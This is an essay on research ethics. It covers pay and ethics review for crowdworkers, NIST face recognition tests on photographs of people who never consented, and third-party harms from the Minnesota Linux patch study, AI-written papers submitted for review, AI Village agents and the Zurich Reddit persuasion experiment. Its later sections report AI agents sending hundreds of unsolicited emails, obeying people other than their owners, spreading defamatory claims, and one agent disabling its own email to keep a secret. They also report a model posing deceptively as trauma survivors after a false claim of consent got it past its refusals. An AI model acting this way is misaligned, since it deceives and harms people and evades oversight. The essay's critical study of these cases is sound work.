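Crowdworkers can be badly paid or distressed by a task whether or not they legally count as research subjects. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, by Hawkins and Mittelstadt, cites estimates that Mechanical Turk workers earn about $3 an hour on average, far below the US federal minimum wage, although about three quarters of them live in the United States. Pay per task makes the hourly rate hard to see, because it depends on how fast each person works. In an experiment that Kaushik ran with other colleagues, for example, workers got $0.15 for each question they wrote about a passage, and some could earn another $0.15 if the question fooled a model.

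Some tasks are unpleasant in themselves. Shmueli and colleagues describe broadcast news annotators who reported nightmares about their work. Their employer, the Linguistic Data Consortium, arranged activities to relieve their stress. Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, and on a strict reading of the definition, those workers were not human subjects. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that only nine of the papers it reviewed discussed the wellbeing of annotators, participants or researchers.

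In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) concludes that researchers should treat crowdworkers as participants to give them protection and oversight. Kaushik and colleagues answer that employees face risks too, and that employment law and workplace safety rules protect them without their being research subjects.

The reply is persuasive on pay. Ethics committees usually worry that researchers will tempt people into taking risks by paying too much, whereas labour law sets minimum pay. Labour law also applies to companies, which buy a great deal of annotation and mostly fall outside the Common Rule. But crowdworkers often have no employment contract, so the labour law that Kaushik and colleagues rely on may not cover them either. They describe the kind of protection that would suit these workers but don't say who will provide it.

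An ethics committee has more to offer when the material is disturbing, since it already deals with warnings, consent and the right to stop. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), paid participants judged posts designed to be plausibly hateful and answered questions about their own experience. Several disclosed discrimination or insecure immigration status. An institutional ethics board had approved the study. The researchers paid 15 to 20 Canadian dollars an hour, limited the length of the questioning, ended it gently and did not press people who gave short answers on sensitive subjects. Review clearly applied because the annotators themselves were being studied. A team that only wanted the labels could have shown people the same posts without asking an ethics board.

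### How often papers mention approval or pay

Of the 703 papers that Shmueli and colleagues examined, 14 mentioned ethics review or an exemption, and 122 mentioned pay. Hawkins and Mittelstadt found ethics review in 10 per cent of crowdsourcing papers at NeurIPS from 2018 to 2021 and in 5 per cent at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, from 2018 to 2022. The rate was 72 per cent in psychology papers that used Mechanical Turk.

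Much of that gap comes from what the workers were doing. Ninety-five per cent of the psychology papers studied the workers' behaviour, compared with 15 per cent of the NeurIPS papers, where most workers were evaluating something. Among the 22 NeurIPS papers that did study behaviour, 45 per cent reported review, still well below psychology, and none of ICLR's nine such papers did. Whether the data were about the workers or merely from them therefore explains only part of the gap.

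In 2021, NeurIPS introduced a checklist that asked authors about worker pay and ethics review. In a year, the share of crowdsourcing papers that disclosed pay rose from 12 to 54 per cent, while the share that reported ethics review went from 18 to 19 per cent. Every team that pays workers knows what it paid, but many may have had no review to report.

The newest large survey, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), covers pay but not ethics approval. The researchers used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 language technology papers. Papers did not report pay for 62.5 per cent of the tasks in 2018–2021 and 36.7 per cent in 2022–2025. The model matched the human coders' agreed answer on pay in about 81 per cent of test cases, so these figures are rough, but the fall is large. The researchers found no clear effect from the checklist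 that language technology conferences adopted in 2022, since reporting was already improving before then and improved more slowly afterwards.

They also found that crowdsourcing's share of the tasks fell from 46.7 to 25 per cent, while the share done by other specified groups, such as students, experts and hired assistants, rose from 32.2 to 53.1 per cent. These groups are often better qualified, but a student may find it harder to refuse a supervisor than a crowdworker would to skip a task.

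McKee made the broadest count of AI papers that report ethics approval, using a language model to analyse the proceedings of NeurIPS for 2021 and 2022 and of AAAI, a general AI conference, for 2021 to 2023. Of the papers that collected original data from people, 25.8 per cent reported independent ethics review, 17.5 per cent reported consent and 24.6 per cent reported pay. At NeurIPS, 53.6 per cent of these papers reported independent review, compared with 9.9 per cent at AAAI.

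All these studies measure what researchers reported, and opinions differ on how well that reflects what they did. *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature* (2021) calls it highly unlikely that anyone who had gone through review would fail to mention it. But Besançon and Isenberg (2026), in *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!*, describe a case where reporting was misleading. In the neighbouring field of data visualisation, they found that only 26 of 189 recent papers with human participants reported both approval and consent. Some of their own earlier papers had the same gap, yet investigations by publishers and institutions showed that the researchers had followed the procedures that existed at the time. A low figure is therefore good evidence of poor reporting and weaker evidence that researchers skipped a required review.

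### What conferences ask in 2026

The NeurIPS checklist still asks whether authors obtained ethics approval or its equivalent, and notes that whether approval is required depends on the country. The conference's code of ethics says data workers should receive at least the minimum wage in the data collector's country, which may be lower than the minimum where the worker lives.

Authors in similar situations answer the approval question differently. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) had people score a model's replies to fictional requests for advice. It answers "Yes", with approval from a departmental committee at Ben-Gurion University, a consent form and pay of £9 an hour. *MemArena* (2026), which also relied on people to judge model outputs, answers "Yes" too, but explains that its three annotators were unpaid, the risk was minimal and "no IRB review was sought". *Are LLM Safety Judges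 Policy-Invariant?* (2026) answers "N/A" because annotation for hire falls below its university's threshold for review. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) answers "N/A" because its annotators were salaried staff, and *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) does so because the annotation was "innocuous".

These are single cases, but they show why a count of "Yes" answers would mean little. The explanation about annotation for hire is close to Kaushik and colleagues' view and may well be right. The "innocuous" explanation is about risk. Low risk can make a study exempt, but it has no bearing on whether the workers are human subjects, and researchers are not supposed to decide for themselves that a study is exempt.

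Conferences also disagree about whether annotators are human subjects. ICLR's code of ethics gives annotators as an example of human subjects, while the language technology checklist, according to McKee, treats the two as distinct. In its reviewer guidelines, ACM FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, asks reviewers to flag improper treatment of "human subjects or data annotators", including unfair pay. A reviewer can therefore object to a wage of $2 an hour without deciding whether the worker was a human subject.

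## Face recognition tests: pictures of people who were never asked

Unlike crowdworkers, who know they are being paid for a task, the people in a benchmark's photographs often don't know that it exists. Face recognition tests are the clearest case, because they need at least two pictures of the same person, and the easiest way to get thousands of such pairs is to reuse pictures taken for another purpose.

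The best-known test is the Face Recognition Vendor Test, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started in 2000. NIST also ran the 1987 speech tests, under its old name. Companies and universities treat the Face Recognition Vendor Test as an objective benchmark, according to *Ghosts in the machine* (Toft Djanegara, 2023), an essay on the immigrants whose photographs the test uses.

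### How the test works

Any organisation in the world may enter NIST's face recognition tests at any time, free of charge, according to *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)*, the February 2020 testimony to a congressional committee by Romine, then head of NIST's information technology laboratory. Developers submit their software rather than its answers, and NIST's staff run it on their own computers and publish the results under the developer's name. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) describes the entries as compiled "black-box" prototypes, so NIST can run them without seeing how they work. NIST gives developers no training data, and the software may not learn from the test images.

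In the simpler of the two main tests, the software compares two photographs and scores how similar the faces are. A score at or above a threshold counts as a match. The false match rate is the share of pairs showing different people that the software wrongly matches, and the false non-match rate is the share of pairs showing the same person that it fails to match. Raising the threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second. NIST therefore sets each system's threshold to give the same false match rate, then compares their false non-match rates.

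*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) lists four sets of pictures in use in June 2019. There were on the order of 100,000 visa photographs from more than 100 countries, a million police mugshots of American adults, and 100,000 photojournalism-style pictures. The fourth set held about 10,000 images from ongoing investigations of child exploitation, showing children "from infancy to late adolescence".

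That set was also by far the hardest. With one false match allowed in 10,000, the best system missed 0.03 per cent of the true matches among visa photographs. On the exploitation images, the best system missed 30 per cent, even though NIST allowed one false match in 100. The best figure had been 47 per cent when Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2017) first reported on these images, in an earlier edition of *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1*. Police searching for abused children have good reason to want these figures.

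### The investigation of 2019 and NIST's reply

In March 2019 the researchers Os Keyes, Nikki Stevens and Jacqueline Wernimont published an article in Slate based on public documents and freedom of information requests. Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals* summarises what they found. NIST's test used images of exploited children, visa applicants (many from Mexico), travellers boarding aircraft, and people the police had arrested, some of them now dead. None of these people had consented. The three researchers called NIST perhaps the worst offender in the field, in a passage quoted in beSpacific's *Government Is Using Most Vulnerable People to Test Facial Recognition Software*. The passage also wrongly describes NIST as the industry's regulator, when NIST only develops voluntary standards.

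The article covered two practices with different risks. NIST keeps most of its test data private, but it has also published some collections for anyone to download. One of these, the Multiple Encounter Dataset, has been in use since 2010 and consists of mugshots, supplied by the FBI, of people who have since died. Keyes and colleagues pointed out that 47.5 per cent of the pictures show Black people, who make up 12.6 per cent of the US population. Including many Black faces in a test helps to measure how well software recognises them, but publishing their arrest photographs disproportionately exposes Black families.

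NIST's spokeswoman, Jennifer Huergo, replied that other agencies had collected the data for their own missions. She said the exploitation images had stayed at the Department of Homeland Security and had never gone to NIST, and that NIST had used other agencies' data "in accordance with Human Subject Protection review and applicable regulations."

This answer is good on custody but vague on review, and later statements are no more precise. Craig Watson, a NIST manager, said in Scientific American's *How NIST Tested Facial Recognition Algorithms for Racial Bias* that the photographs go through human-subject, legal and privacy review before they reach NIST. In 2023 another spokesman said that all of NIST's image datasets are subject to human-subject protection rules. None of the three named the committee or said whether it had approved the research, found it exempt, or decided that the rules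 did not apply.

All three outcomes are possible under the Common Rule. A committee could decide that there is no human subject, because the pictures arrive without names and NIST's staff could not readily find out who the people are. That would be an odd conclusion for a laboratory with so much face recognition software, though the software can name someone only if it has a named picture to compare. A committee could also apply the exemption for existing data, which since the 2017 revision has included a provision for federal agencies that reuse government records. Or it could approve the research and waive consent. None of these routes would have required anyone to ask the people in the pictures, so Huergo's reply and the complaint in Slate can both be correct.

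Keyes and colleagues had asked NIST for comment, and they rejected its reply in the article. They call the appeal to human-subject review "a deflection from conversations about data ethics" in a passage quoted in MetaFilter's *Well this is Bleeping Creepy* (2019), a forum thread about the article. They wanted ethicists and advocates for immigrants and children to write the policies instead.

### The case for testing

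Nine months later NIST published the strongest argument for its own test, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were mugshots, photographs from applications for visas and immigration benefits, and pictures of travellers entering the country. Until then critics had relied largely on studies of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, which is a different task from face recognition.

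Grother and colleagues found that false positive rates (how often an algorithm wrongly matched two people) often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the immigration photographs, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans, although several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces. Women had more false positives than men, and children and old people had more than the middle-aged. False negatives (missing a true match) usually varied by less than a factor of three. In a search for visa fraud, a false positive could lead to a false accusation, detention or deportation, so people like those in the pictures were among those most at risk from these errors.

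*The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. Anyone may submit software, so the 189 algorithms included poor ones, and the best showed very small differences between groups. NIST's findings partly support this, since a few highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives. But that helps only people whose police force or border agency bought one of those algorithms, and a buyer can't identify them without a test.

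Volunteers could have supplied part of this evidence. If *n* people each give one photograph, software can compare *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of different people. To show with reasonable confidence that the false match rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million such pairs without an error, which 2,450 volunteers would provide. The true number is higher because each photograph appears in many pairs, so the comparisons aren't independent. Testing men and women separately from each of the 24 countries in NIST's analysis would take at least 118,000 volunteers, which would be expensive but possible for a government.

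Volunteers could not replace searches through millions of mugshots, however, and people who pose for a good picture don't look like tired travellers at a border desk, which affects the results. In mugshots, Black and white Americans had the lowest false negative rates, but in the poorer border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher false negative rates than others. A test on studio portraits would have missed this. NIST therefore had a sound scientific reason to use real border photographs, but not necessarily to use them without telling anyone.

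### Special Database 18

The case for testing is much weaker for collections that NIST gave away. In 2023 the journalist Jon Keegan asked the agency about a set of 3,248 old mugshots of 1,573 people, which it offered to "qualified" researchers. Keegan's *Special Database 18* reports that, according to the accompanying file, 175 of these people were minors when the police photographed them, including two 12-year-olds. NIST paused distribution, began removing the minors' pictures, and said it was telling everyone who had the data to delete them. The FBI had supplied the set in the 1990s and confirmed that everyone in it was dead and had a criminal record, but as far as NIST knew, nobody had told the families.

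Keegan found the database cited in a study called "Criminal tendency detection from facial images and the gender bias effect". The publisher later retracted the study because the researchers had not sought their ethics committee's approval before working with sensitive biometric data.

The stated reason leaves out the study's most serious flaw, its lack of construct validity. As the criminologist Sarah Lageson told Keegan, a mugshot shows only whom a police officer decided to arrest. Software that separates mugshots from other portraits may be detecting differences in lighting, camera or facial expression, and it can't reveal a tendency to commit crimes, which nobody measured. Committee approval would not have fixed this. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted that committees have approved other systems that purported to detect criminality. A committee applying the American definition of human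 subjects might even have decided that the mugshots needed no review, because the people in them were dead and the definition covers only the living.

### Scraped faces and withdrawn datasets

University and company researchers cannot use a government's visa files, so they took pictures from the internet or filmed people themselves. MegaFace, a University of Washington benchmark, tested whether software could find a face among a million others. Its pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where users had posted them under licences that allowed reuse. The photographers had granted those licences, and the people in the pictures had usually not consented. Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M in 2016, with about 10 million images of 100,000 people gathered from the web. The people it labelled celebrities included journalists, academics and activists, some of them critics of surveillance. DukeMTMC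 consisted of video of more than 2,000 people walking across the Duke University campus, filmed with eight cameras in 2014 to test software that follows a person from one camera to the next.

Microsoft and Duke withdrew their datasets in June 2019, after the artist Adam Harvey and the *Financial Times* drew attention to them, and the University of Washington retired MegaFace in 2020. Duke's case is the most instructive for ethics review because a committee had approved the study. According to the university, the researchers had permission to film indoors and share the data on request, but they filmed outdoors and put the data on an open website. The committee had set sensible limits, but nobody seems to have checked whether the researchers kept to them until outsiders complained.

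Researchers kept using the data after it was withdrawn. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cite MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC or an older set, Labeled Faces in the Wild. They checked whether researchers had used the data or only cited it, and found that MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC had been used hundreds of times in papers published after their withdrawal. Copies remained online, and other groups had published cleaned or relabelled versions outside the original owners' control. Some had also released models trained on MS-Celeb-1M under licences that allowed commercial use, although Microsoft had offered the data for non-commercial research.

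*Datasets*, a textbook chapter on machine learning data, helps explain why this happens. Scientists expect benchmark data to stay available indefinitely so that others can check old results, and scores on an altered dataset are no longer comparable with earlier ones. A researcher who drops MS-Celeb-1M can no longer compare results with everyone who used it. New versions can also add harms, as when other researchers labelled the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild by race, gender and attractiveness. The chapter recommends making a person or body responsible for a dataset throughout its life. It also suggests removing all images of people from general image benchmarks, which would probably leave the ranking of systems much the same, but face recognition tests need those images.

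### What has changed by 2026

In 2023 NIST split its face recognition test into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, which covers identity, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation, which covers other processing of face images. Biometric Update's *NIST unmasks results of presentation attack detection and image defect software testing* gives spoofing detection as an example of the second. The procedures for taking part have not changed, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*.

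The sources of the pictures have changed little. In an October 2026 review of results, the software company Neurotechnology describes tests on visa, mugshot, border and kiosk photographs. It does not mention exploitation images, though its list may be incomplete. In August 2026 the French company IDEMIA reported that it ranked first in searches through mugshots of 12 million people, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026).

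Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or security camera footage. The act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, so it may not stop an academic benchmark. The GDPR already gives face images special protection when someone processes them to identify people. In the United States, Illinois has required private companies since 2008 to get written consent before collecting scans of people's faces, but its law doesn't bind federal agencies such as NIST.

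### Consent, data protection or review of the purpose

The right protection for the exploited children is strict custody of their pictures and a narrow purpose for the test, not consent. Tracing victims years later to ask about a software test could harm them, and many were too young to have agreed to anything. Homeland Security appears to have provided strict custody. A reviewer could reasonably have insisted that companies enter this test only to help find victims, and that NIST not list the results beside the visa photograph scores in a general ranking.

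Visa applicants could be asked for consent, but a box on the form would not be enough, because few people would risk a visa by refusing. NIST's partner agencies could instead tell applicants about the test and let them opt out after the visa decision. The US Privacy Act does not protect most foreign applicants, because it covers only citizens and permanent residents. Toft Djanegara objects that their photographs have become raw material for refining the software. NIST bans developers from learning from the images, but this only partly answers the objection, because developers see their scores, improve their systems and submit again. IDEMIA's errors on visa photographs fell by more than 40 per cent between its 2025 and 2026 submissions.

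For mugshots, much depends on whether the agency distributes the collection. Nobody is exposed if the test set stays locked, but the agency can't recall every copy of a set that it distributed for decades. Neither consent nor data protection law can help subjects who have died. Keegan found the children by sorting the file by age, which someone at NIST could have done in minutes before releasing it.

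Consent and data protection would help most with scraped benchmarks. Researchers could pay volunteers for a few thousand pictures, and a privacy reviewer could refuse to allow an open download. Either safeguard has to come before release, because withdrawing the pictures afterwards works badly.

Whether governments should have better face recognition is a separate question. The ACLU of Florida argues that the technology would be dangerous even if it were perfectly accurate, because governments could use it to follow people to a protest or a doctor. Higher test scores don't resolve that objection and may strengthen it.

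In the June 2019 tables that Grother and colleagues published, software from the Chinese company Yitu missed the fewest matches among the visa photographs, and software from Megvii, also Chinese, missed the fewest among the exploitation images. That October the US Commerce Department, which includes NIST, put both companies and six other Chinese companies on its export blacklist for their part in the surveillance and repression of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. Six of the eight had entries in the June tables. A high place in those tables is valuable advertising, as IDEMIA's announcement shows.

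An ethics committee concerned with the people in the photographs would have had no reason to raise this, and under the clause on long-range effects it should not have, but a reviewer of the test's purpose could have. Excluding such companies would have deprived the US government of its best information about what their systems could do, so it would have been more sensible to ask NIST to test the software and keep the scores off its public ranking.

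## AI agents tested on people outside the study

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions on a computer, such as sending an email or filling in a form, whereas a simple chatbot only replies. NIST's staff can run a face recognition test on their own machines without disturbing anyone outside the agency, but a test of whether an agent can book a restaurant table may leave a real restaurant holding a table for a customer who doesn't exist. Agents can also write to strangers, file worthless reports with busy organisations, or post on websites where people think they are talking to other people.

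In the cases so far, harm came mostly from how researchers obtained their material or from what others might do with the results. In these agent tests, the harm falls on third parties while the evaluation is running. The Common Rule's clause on long-range effects therefore doesn't apply, and a reviewer needn't predict how society will use a score. But the definition of a human subject is still an obstacle to review. The test produces information about the agent, so the restaurant's manager is probably not a subject, even though the agent has interacted with them.

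Running a benchmark also multiplies contact with people outside the study. If its developers run 50 agents through 100 tasks five times each, they complete 25,000 runs. If agents message a real person in one run in a hundred, they send 250 messages in total. Other laboratories may then download the benchmark and run it too.

### Faulty patches for Linux

The best-known dispute about this kind of harm concerned the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and involved no AI. Developers around the world send in changes to the kernel, called patches, and experienced developers known as maintainers decide which to accept. In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether maintainers would notice deliberate faults in patches that looked like repairs. They sent the patches from anonymous addresses without asking anyone's permission.

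IEEE S&P (2021), the security conference that accepted their paper, later published an account of what went wrong. Its four reviewers had ranked the paper in the top 5 per cent of submissions. One member of the programme committee briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, but nobody took it up. After Lu announced the paper on Twitter that November, someone asked whether the group had sought ethics approval. Lu answered that it had not, because this was "a regular bug-patching process". In a letter titled *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, Linderud, Torres-Arias and two other security specialists asked the conference to reconsider.

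At least three months after the experiment, the conference's chairs told the researchers to consult their university's ethics committee. The committee decided that the study was not human-subjects research and was therefore outside its jurisdiction, and the chairs kept the paper. IEEE S&P reports the decision without the committee's reasons, but the definition of human-subjects research suggests a possible reason. Sending patches to people and reading their replies is interaction, so the study could escape review only if the information was about the patching process and not about the maintainers. Under the same reading, a crowdworker who labels cyclists is an assistant and not a subject. That reading is much less convincing here, since the experiment depended on whether particular people noticed a fault. The ethics committee may not have understood this, because the conference's programme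 committee later read the application and concluded that it contained too little detail about the experiment.

Lu's website then described the outcome differently, as an exemption, according to *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (Edge, 2021). Exemptions are for research that does have human subjects, so a reader would have thought that the committee had looked at the risks to the maintainers and found them small.

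None of the faulty patches got into Linux, according to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), but the loss of trust did damage. In April 2021 another member of Lu's group sent patches for a different project, and the maintainers took them for more deliberately faulty ones. The university maintains that these patches were poor but sent in good faith. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, began undoing 190 earlier patches from the university and told colleagues to reject new ones by default. Other developers had to work out which of the earlier patches were sound, and a reader of LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) counted 85 people whom the Linux Foundation's advisory board thanked for helping. Guenter Roeck, another developer, told Lu that the affair had made him much less inclined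 to accept small fixes from people he didn't know, which would make it harder for newcomers with no connection to Minnesota to contribute.

The study had little scientific value. The maintainers rejected all three faulty patches, but not necessarily because of the faults. Even if they accepted such patches 60 per cent of the time, they would reject three in a row about one time in sixteen, so the result is weak evidence of how well review works.

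The programme committee reopened the case and exchanged more than 170 messages about it. The committee objected to the deception, to the failure to tell the maintainers afterwards, and to the risk of putting faults into critical software. It thought a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as informative. The researchers withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on retracting it. IEEE S&P then set up an ethics review committee that can reject papers whatever their technical merit, even if a university's committee has approved them.

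In an open letter of apology, the researchers explained that they hadn't asked the maintainers for permission because the maintainers would then have looked out for the faulty patches. Kroah-Hartman replied in *Re: An open letter to the Linux community* (Greg KH, 2021) that there was nothing to discuss until the university had done what the Linux Foundation asked. The Linux kernel's *Researcher Guidelines* now rule out such experiments unless each developer has agreed, on the grounds that developers' consent to receive patches sent in good faith doesn't extend to patches with deliberate flaws.

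That rule would make it very hard to test reviewers without telling them when the test is happening. An LWN reader pointed to a compromise that many employers use when they send their staff fake phishing emails. A senior person authorises the exercise, and the staff have usually accepted terms that allow it, but they don't know which email is fake.

### Papers by AI systems, and the reviewers who read them

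Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) describes how the Japanese company tested The AI Scientist-v2, a system that plans experiments, runs them and writes them up. The company agreed beforehand with the leaders of ICLR, the machine learning conference, and the organisers of one of its workshops that it would submit three AI-written papers to the workshop and withdraw any that did well. They chose three so as not to overburden the reviewers, who knew that some of the workshop's 43 submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones.

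One paper scored 6.33 on average, above the workshop's usual acceptance threshold, and the other two scored below it. Workshops of this type accept 60 to 70 per cent of submissions, and people at Sakana had picked the three papers from a larger number. The company also had approval from the ethics committee of the University of British Columbia, where some of its collaborators worked. *The AI Scientist-v2*, a talk abstract by Sakana researcher Yamada, repeats both points on ICLR's website.

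Two other companies, Intology and Autoscience, announced that workshops at the same conference had accepted their AI-generated studies. According to TechCrunch's *Academics accuse AI startups of co-opting peer review for publicity* (2025), an ICLR spokesperson confirmed that neither company had informed the conference's leaders, and several academics accused them of using peer review for publicity. Because Intology and Autoscience are private companies spending their own money, they probably didn't need an ethics committee's approval, at least under American rules. Sakana might not have needed it either if it had worked without university partners.

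TechCrunch writes that Sakana obtained the reviewers' consent for its experiment, but Sakana claims only that the reviewers were informed. A reviewer who volunteers for a workshop and then learns about an experiment can object or withdraw, but that is weaker than agreeing to take part. Sakana also says that the papers of an unnamed rival group were only partly the work of AI. That group had acknowledged that people wrote the related work section and polished the language. If so, some reviewers gave their time to an unannounced test of a system that hadn't done all the work.

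The harm to any one reviewer was slight. Sakana's best paper received three reviews, so if its other two did too, the experiment used nine reviews. But most reviewers are unpaid and volunteer to help other researchers improve their work, and reviewing a paper written by an AI product does not do that. An email to the organisers would have removed most of the objection, and the companies could still have run their tests.

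### Acts of kindness by email

AI Village is a public demonstration in which several AI agents, each with its own computer, share a group chat and work towards a goal, and anyone can watch online. Sage, an American non-profit, started it in April 2025 by asking four agents to raise as much money for charity as they could. That Christmas the goal was "Do random acts of kindness", and the software developer Simon Willison reconstructed what happened.

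The agents decided that thanking people was kind. Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, received one of their messages and responded publicly with fury and obscenities. According to the project's summary, quoted in *Rob Pike Angered by 'AI Slop' Spam Sent By Agent Experiment*, the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails to programmers and educators. After people complained that the emails were spam, the agents began writing documentation about asking for consent.

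Adam Binksmith, Sage's director, replied to Willison's account. Gizmodo's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agents Unsolicited Act of Kindness* reports that Binksmith accepted that Pike had had "a strong negative experience" but defended the project because it lets people observe how agents pursue open-ended goals. That is a real benefit, and it is better to learn this from a public demonstration than from a product with millions of users. Observing agents in this way is also research, although Sage had enrolled no participants and the people who received the emails had no part in the project.

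The goal, "do random acts of kindness", sounds harmless and doesn't mention email, so a reviewer would have learned almost nothing from it. The danger was that the agents could write to anybody in the world without a person reading the message first. Ethics committees usually review a plan, but an agent may cause harm through a step that nobody planned. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of eleven case studies of agents with email and other tools, gives more examples. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners and passed on defamatory claims to each other. One disabled its own email program to keep a secret. A reviewer could not have listed these outcomes in advance, but could have asked which accounts the agents controlled and who outside the laboratory they could reach.

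### An experiment that had been through review

Researchers at the University of Zurich consulted an ethics committee about an experiment to test whether a language model could change people's minds on contentious topics. They ran it on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The model made more than a thousand comments over several months, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. In some comments it posed as a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In one version of the experiment, a second model first guessed the other person's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their old posts.

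The users didn't know about the experiment until the forum's moderators made it public in April 2025. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* quotes the instructions to the model, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, so it needn't worry about ethics or privacy. The researchers presumably wrote this to stop the model from refusing. If so, they used false information to get past a safeguard that worked more or less like an ethics committee.

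The word "approval" overstates the committee's role. A university spokeswoman told Ho (2025), a reporter for the *Washington Post*, that the committee had reviewed a project on using AI to reduce political polarisation, which included the forum experiment as one of four studies. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment on Users*, the committee had warned that this study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes. Its decisions were not legally binding, unlike those of an American committee under the Common Rule.

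Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that after the outcry, the university stood by its approval, judging the risks minimal, and gave the principal investigator a warning. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish the results they had obtained by deceiving users.

### Asking about harm instead of subjects

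Security researchers ran into this problem long before there were AI agents. Their studies of networks, malicious software and hijacked computers can disrupt people they never meet. *Bridging the Distance*, a paper on ethics in their field, explains that those at risk include computer owners and the companies that provide the services in between. It concludes that this mixture makes it hard to tell what counts as human-subjects research. In 2009 a group of computer scientists, lawyers and government officials began writing guidelines, according to *Ethics governance development*, a history of the effort. The US government released the result, the *Menlo Report*, in 2012.

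The Menlo Report adapts the three principles of the Belmont Report to information technology and adds a fourth, respect for law and the public interest. Researchers following it should still obtain informed consent, but should also consider people who are not direct subjects, known as secondary stakeholders. The IEEE S&P programme committee relied on this in the Minnesota case. It never agreed on whether the maintainers were human subjects, but decided it didn't have to, because the study had violated the autonomy of secondary stakeholders either way.

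Other security researchers went further and proposed that universities start a review by asking whether research could harm humans, rather than whether it has human subjects. They call work that could cause such harm "human-harming research". A committee would first list everyone the work might affect and how, then decide how much scrutiny the project needs.

The change would have made the most difference to the Minnesota study. Whether researchers learn something about a maintainer by sending a patch is open to interpretation, but the study clearly could have wasted maintainers' time and put faulty code on other people's computers. A committee asking about harm before August 2020 would have had to consider both risks, and could have required the researchers to use the simulated project or get permission from senior developers.

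The new question would also have covered both kinds of AI-written submission. Sakana would have had little more to do, because it had already limited the number of papers, warned the reviewers and arranged the withdrawal. Intology and Autoscience would have had to explain why they couldn't tell the organisers.

AI Village passes ethics review if the reviewer examines only its goal. But the risk of mass unsolicited email is obvious from what the agents are able to do, and Sage could have reduced it by having a person approve each message or by letting the agents write only to volunteers.

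The new question helps least in the Zurich case. The researchers interacted with living people to learn whether those people changed their minds, which is human-subjects research on any reading. A committee did consider harm, and the university still thought the risk minimal after the complaints. It may have been right, since reading a false life story on Reddit usually causes no measurable harm. But the users objected that researchers had deceived them and experimented on them without asking. In the ethics guidelines for its 2025 meeting, USENIX, which runs another leading security conference, distinguishes tangible harms from violations of people's rights, such as the right to informed consent. It counts both, even when a rights violation causes no direct damage. A test that asks only about harm would be weaker than the existing rules for people who already count as human subjects, so it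 makes sense as an addition to those rules, not a replacement.

### Whether almost everything would qualify

Nearly any study can harm somebody a little. One of LWN's readers complained that critics of the Minnesota study had stretched the idea of a human experiment to cover anyone who posts a provocative comment to see the reaction, any shop that varies its prices, and even anyone who submits an honest patch and later mentions it in a paper. René Mayrhofer, one of the people who had written to the conference, answered that wasted time is a harm and that publicly funded universities have to meet a higher standard than shops. His answer defends the standard for universities but leaves its limit unclear, because if wasted time is enough, even a dull questionnaire is human-harming research.

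The kernel's guidelines contain a better test, which is whether the person has already agreed to receive that kind of contact. This removes most of the absurd examples. Maintainers accept that honest patches will sometimes be bad, so an honest bad patch needs no ethics review, but a deliberately faulty one does. Workshop reviewers expect weak papers, but Intology and Autoscience had not asked theirs whether they would help a company evaluate its software. People on r/changemyview want strangers to argue with them, but they haven't agreed to argue with invented ones.

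Pike has a public reputation and no doubt gets thank-you letters from people who never asked permission to write. Nobody would want a student to apply to an ethics committee before sending one. The AI Village emails differed in that there were hundreds of them and nobody behind them felt grateful. It would be easier to write a rule about the number of emails than about gratitude. Any threshold, say 20 messages, would be arbitrary, but regulators often set arbitrary thresholds.

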